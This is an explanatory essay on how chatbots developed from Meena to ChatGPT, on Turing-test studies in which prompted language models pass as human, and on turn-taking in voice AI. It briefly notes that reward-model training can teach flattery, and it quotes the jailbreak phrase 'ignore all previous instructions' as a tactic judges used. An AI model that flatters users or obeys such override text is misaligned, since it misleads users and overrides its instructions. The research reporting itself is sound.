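In training, the model works through text that people have written. At each position it predicts the next token, and the training software then adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to make the token that the person wrote a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

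Researchers use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts new text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities). A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gave every token in an 8,000-token vocabulary the same probability would score 8,000.

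*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and a perplexity of 10.2. The researchers trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, split into 867 million pairs, each with a reply and up to seven preceding messages. Meena used a version of the transformer, a kind of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can use each earlier token directly and give more weight to the relevant ones, whereas the networks of 2015 mostly worked from a running summary of the earlier text.

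### Did better prediction make better conversation?

Adiwardana and colleagues had people chat with Meena about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, and asked whether each of its replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to what had just been said. If somebody says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. They needed to ask about specificity because evasive replies often make sense. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

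The overall score is the average of two percentages, one for making sense and one for being specific. The full version of Meena scored 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%, with 97% for making sense but only 75% for being specific. Mitsuku, a chatbot with hand-written rules that had won a Turing-style contest five times, scored 56%, as did Cleverbot.

More importantly, in a comparison of many versions of Meena, those with lower perplexity (better prediction of text) held better conversations. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the overall score. The Google team could therefore improve conversation by improving prediction, which they already knew how to do with larger networks and more text. This was better evidence for forecasting than a falling word error rate in speech recognition, because it linked a measure that engineers could lower to the quality of whole replies.

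The evidence was limited because every point on the line was a version of the same program, and Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. Meena reached 72% through prediction alone, and the remaining seven points came from a filter and a better way of choosing words. The human score came from company volunteers who knew they were talking to a person, while people who talk to a chatbot sometimes say odd things to test it. The two questions also didn't measure whether a program was pleasant. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot built to keep people coming back, scored only 31%, although the volunteers found that it showed empathy and personality.

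How a program picks its tokens strongly affects the quality of its replies. When researchers had Meena search for the most probable replies to "Why do you like the ocean?", it produced ten dull ones, mostly variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Meena therefore drew 20 replies at random according to the probabilities and used the most probable of those. A setting called temperature, which was 0.88 for Meena, controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

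The random draws were livelier, but they read as if different people had written them. In one answer about the ocean, the speaker had moved to Hawaii to study marine biology. In another the speaker lived in California, and in a third had been born in the desert. A model that predicts what people would say has learned from many people, which explains why early neural chatbots contradicted themselves. For the same reason, such a model can play many characters once something specifies which one.

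### From Meena to ChatGPT

A model trained only to predict text writes a plausible continuation of its input. Given "I'm nervous about the trip", it might write a sympathetic reply, the next line of a short story, or three more complaints from the same traveller. Further training makes the model consistently reply as the other speaker in a conversation.

Google's next conversational model, LaMDA, announced in 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters, over fifty times as many as Meena. After training LaMDA on dialogue and web pages, Google fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. Workers rated its replies on whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. LaMDA learned to predict those ratings for its own draft replies, so it could discard drafts predicted to be unsafe and give the best of the rest. It also learned to look up facts with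 a search tool, because a fluent model can easily produce false statements.

OpenAI went further in using human judgement, with a method it applied to its InstructGPT models in early 2022 and then to ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. First, people wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on those. Next, the model produced several answers to the same request, and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which scores each answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the estimated chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point.

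Finally, the language model wrote new answers and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it might drift towards strange text that happened to score well. Young had recommended reinforcement learning for assistants, but open-ended chat had lacked a way to score replies that are neither right nor wrong. The reward model provided one. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So the larger model already had most of the necessary ability, and a comparatively small amount of human feedback made it much easier to talk to. A weakness of the method is that the model learns to flatter if raters like answers that agree with them.

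### "I'm nervous about the trip"

When an intent-based assistant tells a user that storms are coming to Dallas, the user might say, "I'm nervous about the trip." The remark matches no command, so the assistant runs a web search or gives a stock reply.

A conversational language model receives the whole exchange as one text, including the question about the weekend, the forecast, and the user's remark about being nervous. In its training data, people who mention a trip and a storm and then say they are nervous are usually afraid of the flight or the drive, and good replies tend to acknowledge the fear and ask about it. The model can therefore respond to the worry without having a category for it. To illustrate with invented figures, the most likely first token might be "That's", at 30%, with "Are" at 10% and "Don't" at 2%. The full reply might be "That's understandable with storms in the forecast.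 Are you flying or driving?" If the user answers "flying, and I hate it", the answer becomes part of the text, and the next reply can build on it.

Now suppose the developer puts a persona prompt before the conversation. It says the assistant is Frank, a retired airline pilot who is fond of the user, speaks in short sentences, has a dry sense of humour and never makes a fuss. The model's parameters stay the same, but it now bases its predictions on different text, so every probability in the formula depends on the persona as well as the conversation. A man like Frank would seldom begin with "That's completely understandable", so the probability of "That's" might fall to 5% and that of "Don't" might rise to 20%. The reply might be "Don't be. Pilots hate storms too, so we go round them."

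The persona remains in the text at every turn, which helps the model stay in character. But it is only an instruction, and the rest of the conversation and the habits the model acquired in fine-tuning can weaken its effect. After an hour, Frank may well start to sound like a polite assistant again. He also knows things a retired pilot would not, unless the developer forbids this in the prompt. Still, a developer can write or rewrite him in a minute, whereas Apple's writers had to create Siri's personality by scripting each joke.

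### The Alexa Prize after ChatGPT

The students in the 2023 round had language models that could follow written instructions. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports that for the first time some socialbots were competitive without any hand-written conversation. *GauchoChat* (2023) describes how the winner used a language model as its main source of replies, with prompts chosen to suit the user's intent, persona and emotion. The team also used a language model to look for signs that the user was getting bored.

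Users nevertheless gave lower ratings than in 2021. Near the finals, the best weekly average was 3.50, compared with 3.56 in 2021 and 3.71 in 2020. Johnston and colleagues attributed this partly to higher expectations, since the public by then had access to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Long pauses spoil a spoken conversation, and several teams chose smaller models to avoid them, so the ratings are a poor measure of the best models of 2023. To shorten the pauses, Stanford's team guessed what the user might say next and prepared answers while the socialbot was still talking. The programs still contradicted themselves at times and often changed the subject before the user was ready.

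The 2023 round appears to have been the last. In Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for its 2025–26 university contest, the subject is software agents.

### What the forecasters had not foreseen

Several forecasters of the 2010s had identified part of what was needed. Hinton pointed to neural networks and Carpenter to data, but the forecasters did not describe how general the training task could be. A language model can learn to converse from novels, manuals and arguments between strangers, even though nobody wrote these to train an assistant.

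Language models can recognize that a flat rock can serve as a chair, though nobody built that ability on purpose. A model predicts stories about hikers better if it captures what people sit on, so the ability was a by-product of improving text prediction, which companies did want. The LessWrong contributor who saw no market for programs with this ability was sensible about what companies would want to build, but assumed that somebody would have to build it deliberately.

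As late as 2020, even people who built chatbots for a living missed this. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that fully solving the problems of conversation would probably require a system as intelligent as a human. Sarah Fillwock, who led the Emora team, said that even huge models had only "hit-and-miss success" with common sense, and looked forward to methods that modelled it explicitly. Her description was fair at the time, but Meena's results, by then seven months old, suggested that larger models would make fewer such mistakes.

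Forecasters had also mostly assumed that assistants would learn to do practical tasks before they could hold a good conversation. At its release, ChatGPT could discuss a fear of flying but could not look up the flight.

### What current models add

Models can now take in far more of a conversation than they once could. Meena could take in only the previous 128 tokens, or roughly 85 words. Leading models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or more than 80 hours of talk at an ordinary pace. A remark from the start of a long conversation can therefore still affect a reply at the end, although models do not always make good use of everything in a very long text.

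Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Usually, separate software saves notes or old conversations, finds the parts that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before replying, while the model itself stays the same. An assistant can then ask a user who was worried about a flight to Dallas how it went, provided that the software saved the worry and retrieves it at the right moment.

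A language model can act through tools, which are services such as a weather forecast or a calendar. The developer gives the model a list of these services and the details each one requires. When a service would help, the model writes a request in the proper format, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text for the model to use. The services and their details serve the same purpose as the intents and slots of older assistants, but the language model now chooses the service, fills in the details and words the answer. It can still reply to a nervous traveller when no service applies.

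## Can people tell an AI from a person in a text conversation?

A language model with a persona prompt is well suited to Turing's imitation game because it can reply to any remark in character. Earlier chatbots could do much less, and the most famous of them relied a good deal on a clever choice of character.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. After five-minute conversations, 33% of the judges believed it was human. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine.

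Few researchers accepted the claim. The organisers had taken their 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast about the year 2000, but Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a rule for scoring the game. The program's character also lowered the judges' expectations, because people forgive a boy writing in a foreign language for not knowing things or missing the point of a question. Weizenbaum had made ELIZA a psychotherapist for much the same reason.

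### The first tests of GPT-4

In 2023 about 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which players chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a language model. They correctly identified language models 60% of the time and people 73% of the time. But players were also being judged themselves, and some pretended to be bots to mislead their partners.

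Later that year, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) separated the roles of judge and partner. In its public two-party test, a judge questioned one partner for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games and tried many prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. They took ELIZA for human in 22% of games and real people in 66%.

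The best prompt described someone young and cheeky who typed in lowercase, used as few words as possible, was bad at maths and didn't mind admitting ignorance. Prompts that asked for more spelling mistakes generally did better. Temtsin and colleagues reasonably compare this persona to Eugene Goostman. The results also show that a claim about whether a model passes makes sense only if it specifies the prompt.

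*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a later, more controlled experiment in which 500 online workers each played one game. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the older GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA. The title is based on GPT-4's rate not being significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. But judges took real people for human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4, so as a group they could distinguish GPT-4 from a person, though not very well. In a follow-up, judges took the newer GPT-4o for human 77% of the time.

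### A person and a machine side by side

Jones and Bergen moved on to the harder three-party test in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. *PNAS* published a longer version in May 2026, titled *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The results for the five-minute games are the same in both, but the journal version adds a set of fifteen-minute games.

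The researchers recruited 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and then repeated the experiment with 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw two chat windows, exchanged messages in both for up to five minutes, and then said which partner was human, why, and how confident they were. Software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that its speed would not reveal it. Across 1,023 games, the typical conversation had eight messages, or about four from each side.

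Every language model had a basic prompt that explained the game, supplied some recent news and told the model to convince the judge that it was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 also played some games with a persona prompt, which described a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

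The table gives each machine's win rate, for which 50% is chance.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4o played only with the basic prompt, so its poor result is weak evidence about its ability. It had done well in the two-party game when it had a persona.

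Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check the judges. If the judges had clicked at random, they would have picked each machine as the human half the time, and the machines would have seemed to pass as human. The judges picked ELIZA only 23% of the time, so they must have been paying enough attention to catch a crude program, though they might still have been too hasty to notice subtler faults. Many of those who did pick ELIZA thought it behaved too badly to be an AI, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

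ELIZA's scores also show that a 30% pass mark is low, since this program from the 1960s came within three points of it among online workers.

### How strong is the result?

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of its 147 games against online workers, or 75.5%. The standard error, which measures how much this percentage would vary if the experiment were repeated, is √(0.755 × 0.245 / 147), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 69% to 82%.

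If the judges had been guessing, the machine would have won 73.5 of the 147 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(147 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.1 games. Its 111 wins are about six standard deviations above that average. Jones and Bergen report 5.87 because they divided the logarithm of the odds, ln(111/36) = 1.126, by its standard error, √(1/111 + 1/36) = 0.192. On either calculation, guessing would produce a result this lopsided less than once in ten million experiments. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so the result could not have come from a few gullible judges being fooled repeatedly.

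LLaMa's result with the students is much less certain. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 55%. That is compatible with guessing, but also with judges who can spot the machine 64% of the time. Counting the result as a pass treats the failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. Any test that a machine passes by scoring about 50% has this weakness.

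By contrast, judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than real people. Judges compare each partner with their idea of how people and AI write, and a slangy, offhand machine may fit their idea of a person better than a real student who writes politely in full sentences. The researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from a person either, because reversing every judge's verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of games.

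### What gave the machine away

Most judges simply chatted. They asked about the partner's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, although judges who asked about human experiences in the 2024 experiment had been right 75% of the time. People have written a great deal about experiences such as being in love, and models trained on that writing can describe them well.

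When judges explained their verdicts, they mentioned the partner's use of language in 27% of games and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Some could only say that one partner felt right. They put less weight on knowledge, which was reasonable because computers have long been better than people at arithmetic and can now recall far more facts. A correct answer to a hard question is therefore no sign of a human. Judges who chose a partner for not knowing something "that any AI should know" tended to be right, but a prompt can make a model claim ignorance, just as Turing's imaginary machine got a sum wrong.

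Students were harder to fool than online workers, whichever machine they faced. They asked more questions about logic and maths, and they could ask about campus life and current slang. But they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference. Knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots did not reliably help either group.

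### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is a short time to question two partners at once. For the journal version, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games, each fifteen minutes long, with 205 online workers. The typical conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The judges still could not pick out the language models, but GPT-5's lead over people was barely statistically significant. Temtsin and colleagues note that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had in the shorter games, and that either the model or the extra time could be the cause.

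LLaMa provides a cleaner comparison, because the same model with the same persona played against online workers in both sets of games. Its win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones. That drop could be chance (it is about 1.6 standard errors), but ELIZA's win rate fell too, from 27% to 17%. The extra ten minutes probably helped judges a little. Growing familiarity with AI may also have helped, since the longer games took place later.

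### A test that the machine failed

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-party games with no time limit, and the judges identified the machine in 36 of them.

They also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because Turing had asked whether a machine would fool judges as often as the man did. Judges were wrong in 21 of the 37 games with a man and a woman, so by Turing's standard the machine needed to fool about 21 judges.

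The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why machines had passed earlier tests. Their own games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four ended within five minutes. But judges who took longer were not significantly more accurate, although the study had little chance of finding such an effect because only one verdict in the games against the machine was wrong. The machines also passed in the fifteen-minute games, which lasted about as long as these.

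The choice of model and prompt probably mattered more. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo because it was cheaper than GPT-4. OpenAI had released it more than a year before GPT-4.5. They prompted it to act as a student at the university, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors and rarely ask a question back. Few students chat this way. They also told it to pause before answering, but a language model can't delay its own messages unless other software holds them back. In San Diego, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also lost most of their games without a good persona.

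The judges may have been more careful too. They had practised beforehand and sat in a supervised room, whereas online workers play at home and may be doing other things at the same time. Temtsin and colleagues describe another three-party test in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

The New Zealand experiment shows convincingly that one older model failed with one awkward prompt. Temtsin and colleagues think the result may extend to other language models, but that is much more doubtful.

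### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) reported a test that also had no time limit but used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail in Finnish because language models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. The judge sent each question to a person and the model, saw both answers together, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

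The result is imprecise because there were so few games. Of the 33 judges who reached a decision, 52% were right (confidence interval about 34% to 69%), so the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The design also helped the model, because the software gave it the length of the person's answer and hid any difference in speed. Judges asked only about five questions on average, although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

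Even so, in tests without a time limit, ChatGPT 5.2 fooled 16 of 36 judges, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had fooled one of 37. Removing the time limit is clearly not enough for judges to reliably identify a recent model as an AI.

Many of the Finnish judges went wrong by trusting slang. In 23 question-and-answer rounds, they picked an answer as human because it used colloquial Finnish. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and unsure 6 times. Judges did better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or on known weaknesses of language models. Earlier studies used the same kind of game to test whether people could pass as members of a group they did not belong to, and language was the most reliable clue. A group's way of talking is hard for a human outsider to pick up but easy for a language model. In a previous test among rock climbers, a model had mastered the slang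 but could not talk convincingly about fear.

### Does the text itself give the machine away?

Judges may fail to tell a machine's writing from a person's because there is no difference or because they miss it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities, with 3,824 people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges. Each judge read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then saw two correct answers to a question about the story. One answer was by a person and the other by a model, and the judge had to say which was which.

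The researchers scored how well judges could tell human answers from AI ones, on a scale where 0 means guessing and higher numbers are better. People asked to pick out the human answer scored 1.10 against answers from GPT-4 and 0.27 against answers from GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it judged the same material. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could identify the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5.

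GPT-5's answers had therefore become more like human ones, but people were also missing clues. They still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but did not work for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers differed from human ones mainly in having more punctuation and fewer typing errors. But these were single written answers, and the models were not trying to pass as human. A persona prompt with an instruction to make typing errors might remove some of the clues.

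In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games in San Diego. One conversation in each pair was with a person and the other was with an AI trying to pass as one, and the programs had to pick the one with the person. The judges in those games had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

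The persona prompt made the machine harder to detect for both language models and people. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one, GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, and people's from 69% to 40%. GPTZero did about as well either way. It detects text made up of words to which a language model would assign high probability, and the persona evidently did not hide that pattern. But GPTZero identified ELIZA, which isn't a language model, as a machine only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 did so every time.

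The comparison with people is not quite fair. The human judges had to think up questions and follow two live conversations, while the software read finished transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar text. But GPTZero's success shows that the persona-prompted models still wrote differently from people, in ways the human judges did not notice.

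### What does a pass show?

Jones and Bergen say the test measures "substitutability", or whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They have good evidence that it can in short text conversations between strangers. Passing as human is probably easier in everyday conversations than in the experiments, because the judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

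The experiments are much weaker evidence of intelligence, because judges rarely tested it. They also don't help answer Searle's question of whether a program that talks like a person understands anything.

A long-standing objection to the Turing test is that people are poor judges and will see a mind in almost anything that talks. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that Turing knew this. Turing wrote in 1948 that playing chess against a machine could feel like playing against something alive. According to Gonçalves, Turing still wanted ordinary people as judges, partly because experts have the opposite bias and stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they can explain how it works. These reasons explain Turing's choice but don't show that ordinary people judge well.

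The three-party test deals with gullibility better, because a judge who finds everyone convincing still has to choose, and will pick the machine as the human about half the time. Gullibility therefore can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. It might explain LLaMa's 56%, except that the same judges so often identified ELIZA as a machine.

However, mistaken beliefs about AI can explain a score above 50%. Judges who think that only people use slang will choose a machine that uses it over a person who writes plainly. In their preprint, Jones and Bergen argued that tricks of style could not be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than "each real person" it is compared with. The journal version corrects this to half of them but keeps the argument. The Finnish results count against it, because a feature of style misled the judges there. Part of the machines' success therefore depends on what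 people currently believe about AI, and may shrink as they learn. In the 2023 game, judges became more accurate the more games they played.

Critics can also object that the experimenters deserve some of the credit because they supplied the persona. Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines built specially to pass his test. In 1951 Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". That standard rules out Eugene Goostman, whose developers wrote the character into the program. GPT-4.5 is a harder case because it learned to converse from a huge range of text, but the persona prompt told it to show human failings that, on Gonçalves's reading, Turing wanted a machine to pick up through learning. Gonçalves still accepts that language models now pass.

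Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to adopt the persona without a prompt. They concede that the failures with the basic prompt are significant, because those models had been told they were in a Turing test and still did not work out how to behave.

Segersven and Henttonen's model did better on this point. They described their experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write the prompt. The result described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes unfinished sentences, forgets details and is sometimes evasive, and it included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers added only an instruction about length. When asked, ChatGPT could thus identify many of the habits that give a language model away.

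## Can an AI pass for a person when it speaks aloud?

When GPT-4.5 fooled judges in San Diego, software delayed its typed messages so that it would not seem too quick. A machine that speaks tends to answer too late instead. Listeners also notice things in its voice that typed messages don't contain.

### What speech adds to the words

English speakers typically leave a gap of about 250 milliseconds (ms) between turns in a conversation, according to earlier research cited in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026). People need roughly 600 ms to prepare even a single word, so a listener has to use the grammar, meaning and melody of a sentence to predict when it will end, and plan a reply while the other person is still talking.

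People also talk over each other. Listeners murmur "mhm" or "yeah", which linguists call backchannels, to show they are following without asking for a turn. A speaker who says "um" is often keeping the turn while looking for a word. Intonation can make "You're flying on Saturday" a question, or make "I'm fine" mean the opposite. People take audible breaths, especially before long sentences. Most writing leaves all this out, so a language model learns little about it from text.

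### Three ways to build a machine that talks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs the company has used for ChatGPT's voice feature. The original was a chain of three models. A recogniser turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. Developers can use any language model in such a chain. But the transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the user is cheerful or in tears, and the synthesiser usually has to set its tone from the reply's text alone.

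The second design uses a single model that takes in and produces audio. Software cuts the audio into short slices and represents each slice with a few tokens from a fixed list. The model predicts audio tokens much as a language model predicts text, so it can detect the user's tone and vary the tone of its reply. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, but it still took strict turns. It waited for silence before answering and could mistake a pause for the end of the user's turn.

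A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. At every step, it takes in the newest slice of the user's audio and predicts the next slice of its own, which may be part of a word, a murmur or silence. The same prediction therefore determines both what the model says and when it speaks.

### A latency budget

The table adds up the delay before a listener hears the first word of a reply. The 500 ms wait for silence is the documented default for OpenAI's GPT Realtime, an audio model for developers. The other figures are round numbers assumed for a fast system.

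| Step | Chain of three models | Single turn-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for silence | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Finish the transcript | 100 ms | – |
| Compose the start of the reply | 350 ms | 400 ms, including the sound |
| Produce the first sound | 150 ms | – |
| Carry audio over the network, both ways | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,200 ms | 1,000 ms |

Both totals are realistic, and both are at least four times the usual human gap. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) found that GPT Realtime began its reply after a median of about 0.5 seconds when it received a signal that the speaker had finished. It took 1.0 to 1.1 seconds when it had to detect the silence itself. A chain can be much slower. The video agents that Barrington, Bohacek and Farid tested took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply.

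A voice assistant waits for silence before it replies, and that wait alone is twice as long as a person's usual delay, so faster computers would not close the gap. Shortening the wait causes more interruptions. When Bastani and Modarressi cut it from 500 to 300 ms, GPT Realtime talked into a speaker's pause 26% of the time, up from 17%. The median pause was 970 ms, though the researchers had excluded any shorter than 600 ms. People often pause for longer in the middle of a turn than they wait between turns, so no fixed waiting time can suit both.

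OpenAI also offers a detector that uses the speaker's words to estimate whether they have finished. With the detector set to wait longest, GPT Realtime talked during only 6% of the pauses, but its first words typically came six seconds after the speaker had started talking again.

A full-duplex model doesn't need to wait for a set length of silence before it responds. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, processes audio in 80 ms slices and has a further 80 ms delay built in, so it can in theory respond within 160 ms. Its developers reported about 200 ms in practice, which is as fast as a person responds.

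### From Google Duplex to GPT-Live

In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the staff did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. This was an early case of AI passing for a person in live speech, but under favourable conditions. Google had chosen the recordings, the staff had no reason to be suspicious, and Duplex could handle only a few kinds of call, on which Google had trained it extensively. In 2019 Google told the *New York Times* that people started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in during about 15% of those the software started. After criticism of the first demonstration, Google said that Duplex would identify itself.

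In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model that could take in and produce speech on any subject. OpenAI gave its average response time as 320 ms, compared with 2.8 seconds for its earlier chain of models with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Two months later, Kyutai demonstrated Moshi, which responded faster and had no fixed turns. But Moshi was a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, and held conversations less well.

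In February 2025 Sesame, an American start-up, released a demonstration of two voices, Maya and Miles, which focused on making the voice suit the conversation. In Sesame's own listening tests, people who heard isolated clips had no clear preference between its synthetic speech and recordings of a person. When they also heard the preceding conversation, they preferred the recordings. The company acknowledged that its model generated the content of a conversation but did not handle turn-taking. It expected full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, to solve this.

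OpenAI adopted full duplex for ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode had until then used a model from the GPT-4o era, so for about two years many people's idea of talking to AI came from a system well behind the best text models. GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm", stay quiet while a user thinks, and keep talking while a stronger model works on a hard question in the background. Handing off hard questions addresses a weakness of models like Moshi, which must be small enough to respond many times a second.

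In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after conversations of five to ten minutes, but the company published no comparison with human speakers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) adds that Speak, a language-teaching company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than it had with earlier turn-based systems.

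### How well do they take turns?

Bastani and Modarressi compared voice systems' behavior with people's at the same moments in 176 unscripted conversations. They tested the systems at 300 pauses where the human listener had stayed quiet. GPT Realtime, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice, all using silence detectors, stayed quiet at no more than 2% of these pauses. Often they avoided interrupting only because they were so slow to respond that the other person had already resumed speaking.

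The two full-duplex models were better at keeping quiet. Moshi stayed silent at 39% of the pauses and PersonaPlex, a 2026 model from Nvidia, at 22%. But Moshi was often already talking when the other person's turn ended, and at 19% of turn ends it produced no words. Even the systems that took turns properly talked too much. Grok Voice's typical reply was 1.4 times as long as the person's, and GPT Realtime's and Gemini's were more than three times as long.

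The test required the commercial systems to reply whenever their detector registered a silence, so they might do better in an application with different settings. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in 14 models, using recordings of real conversations and some synthetic ones. The four commercial models, which included newer versions of OpenAI's and Alibaba's systems, always stopped when a user interrupted them. They started a reply at the right time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases, and gave a suitable backchannel in at most 3.8%. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model with a special token for backchannels, did so in 31%, which suggests that developers can train models to do this.

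Some of the failures involved meaning as well as timing. A person who hears "yes, yes, I know that bit" skips ahead, but when a user wanted a shorter answer and the models rightly kept talking, they shortened the answer less than 5% of the time on average.

Neither study included GPT-Live. Dong and colleagues did test GPT-Realtime-2.1, and OpenAI reports that GPT-Live scores 30 percentage points higher than that model on a different test of turn-taking. The two studies therefore probably understate what the best system of late 2026 can do.

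Current systems also tend to ignore the user's tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in situations where the words and the delivery both mattered, and all four acted on the words rather than the delivery. In one example, reproduced in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, an emergency caller is crying but insists that everything is fine, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ends the call. The systems could usually recognise distress when the researchers asked them about it directly, but telling them to pay attention to the voice helped only partly.

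### The voice on its own

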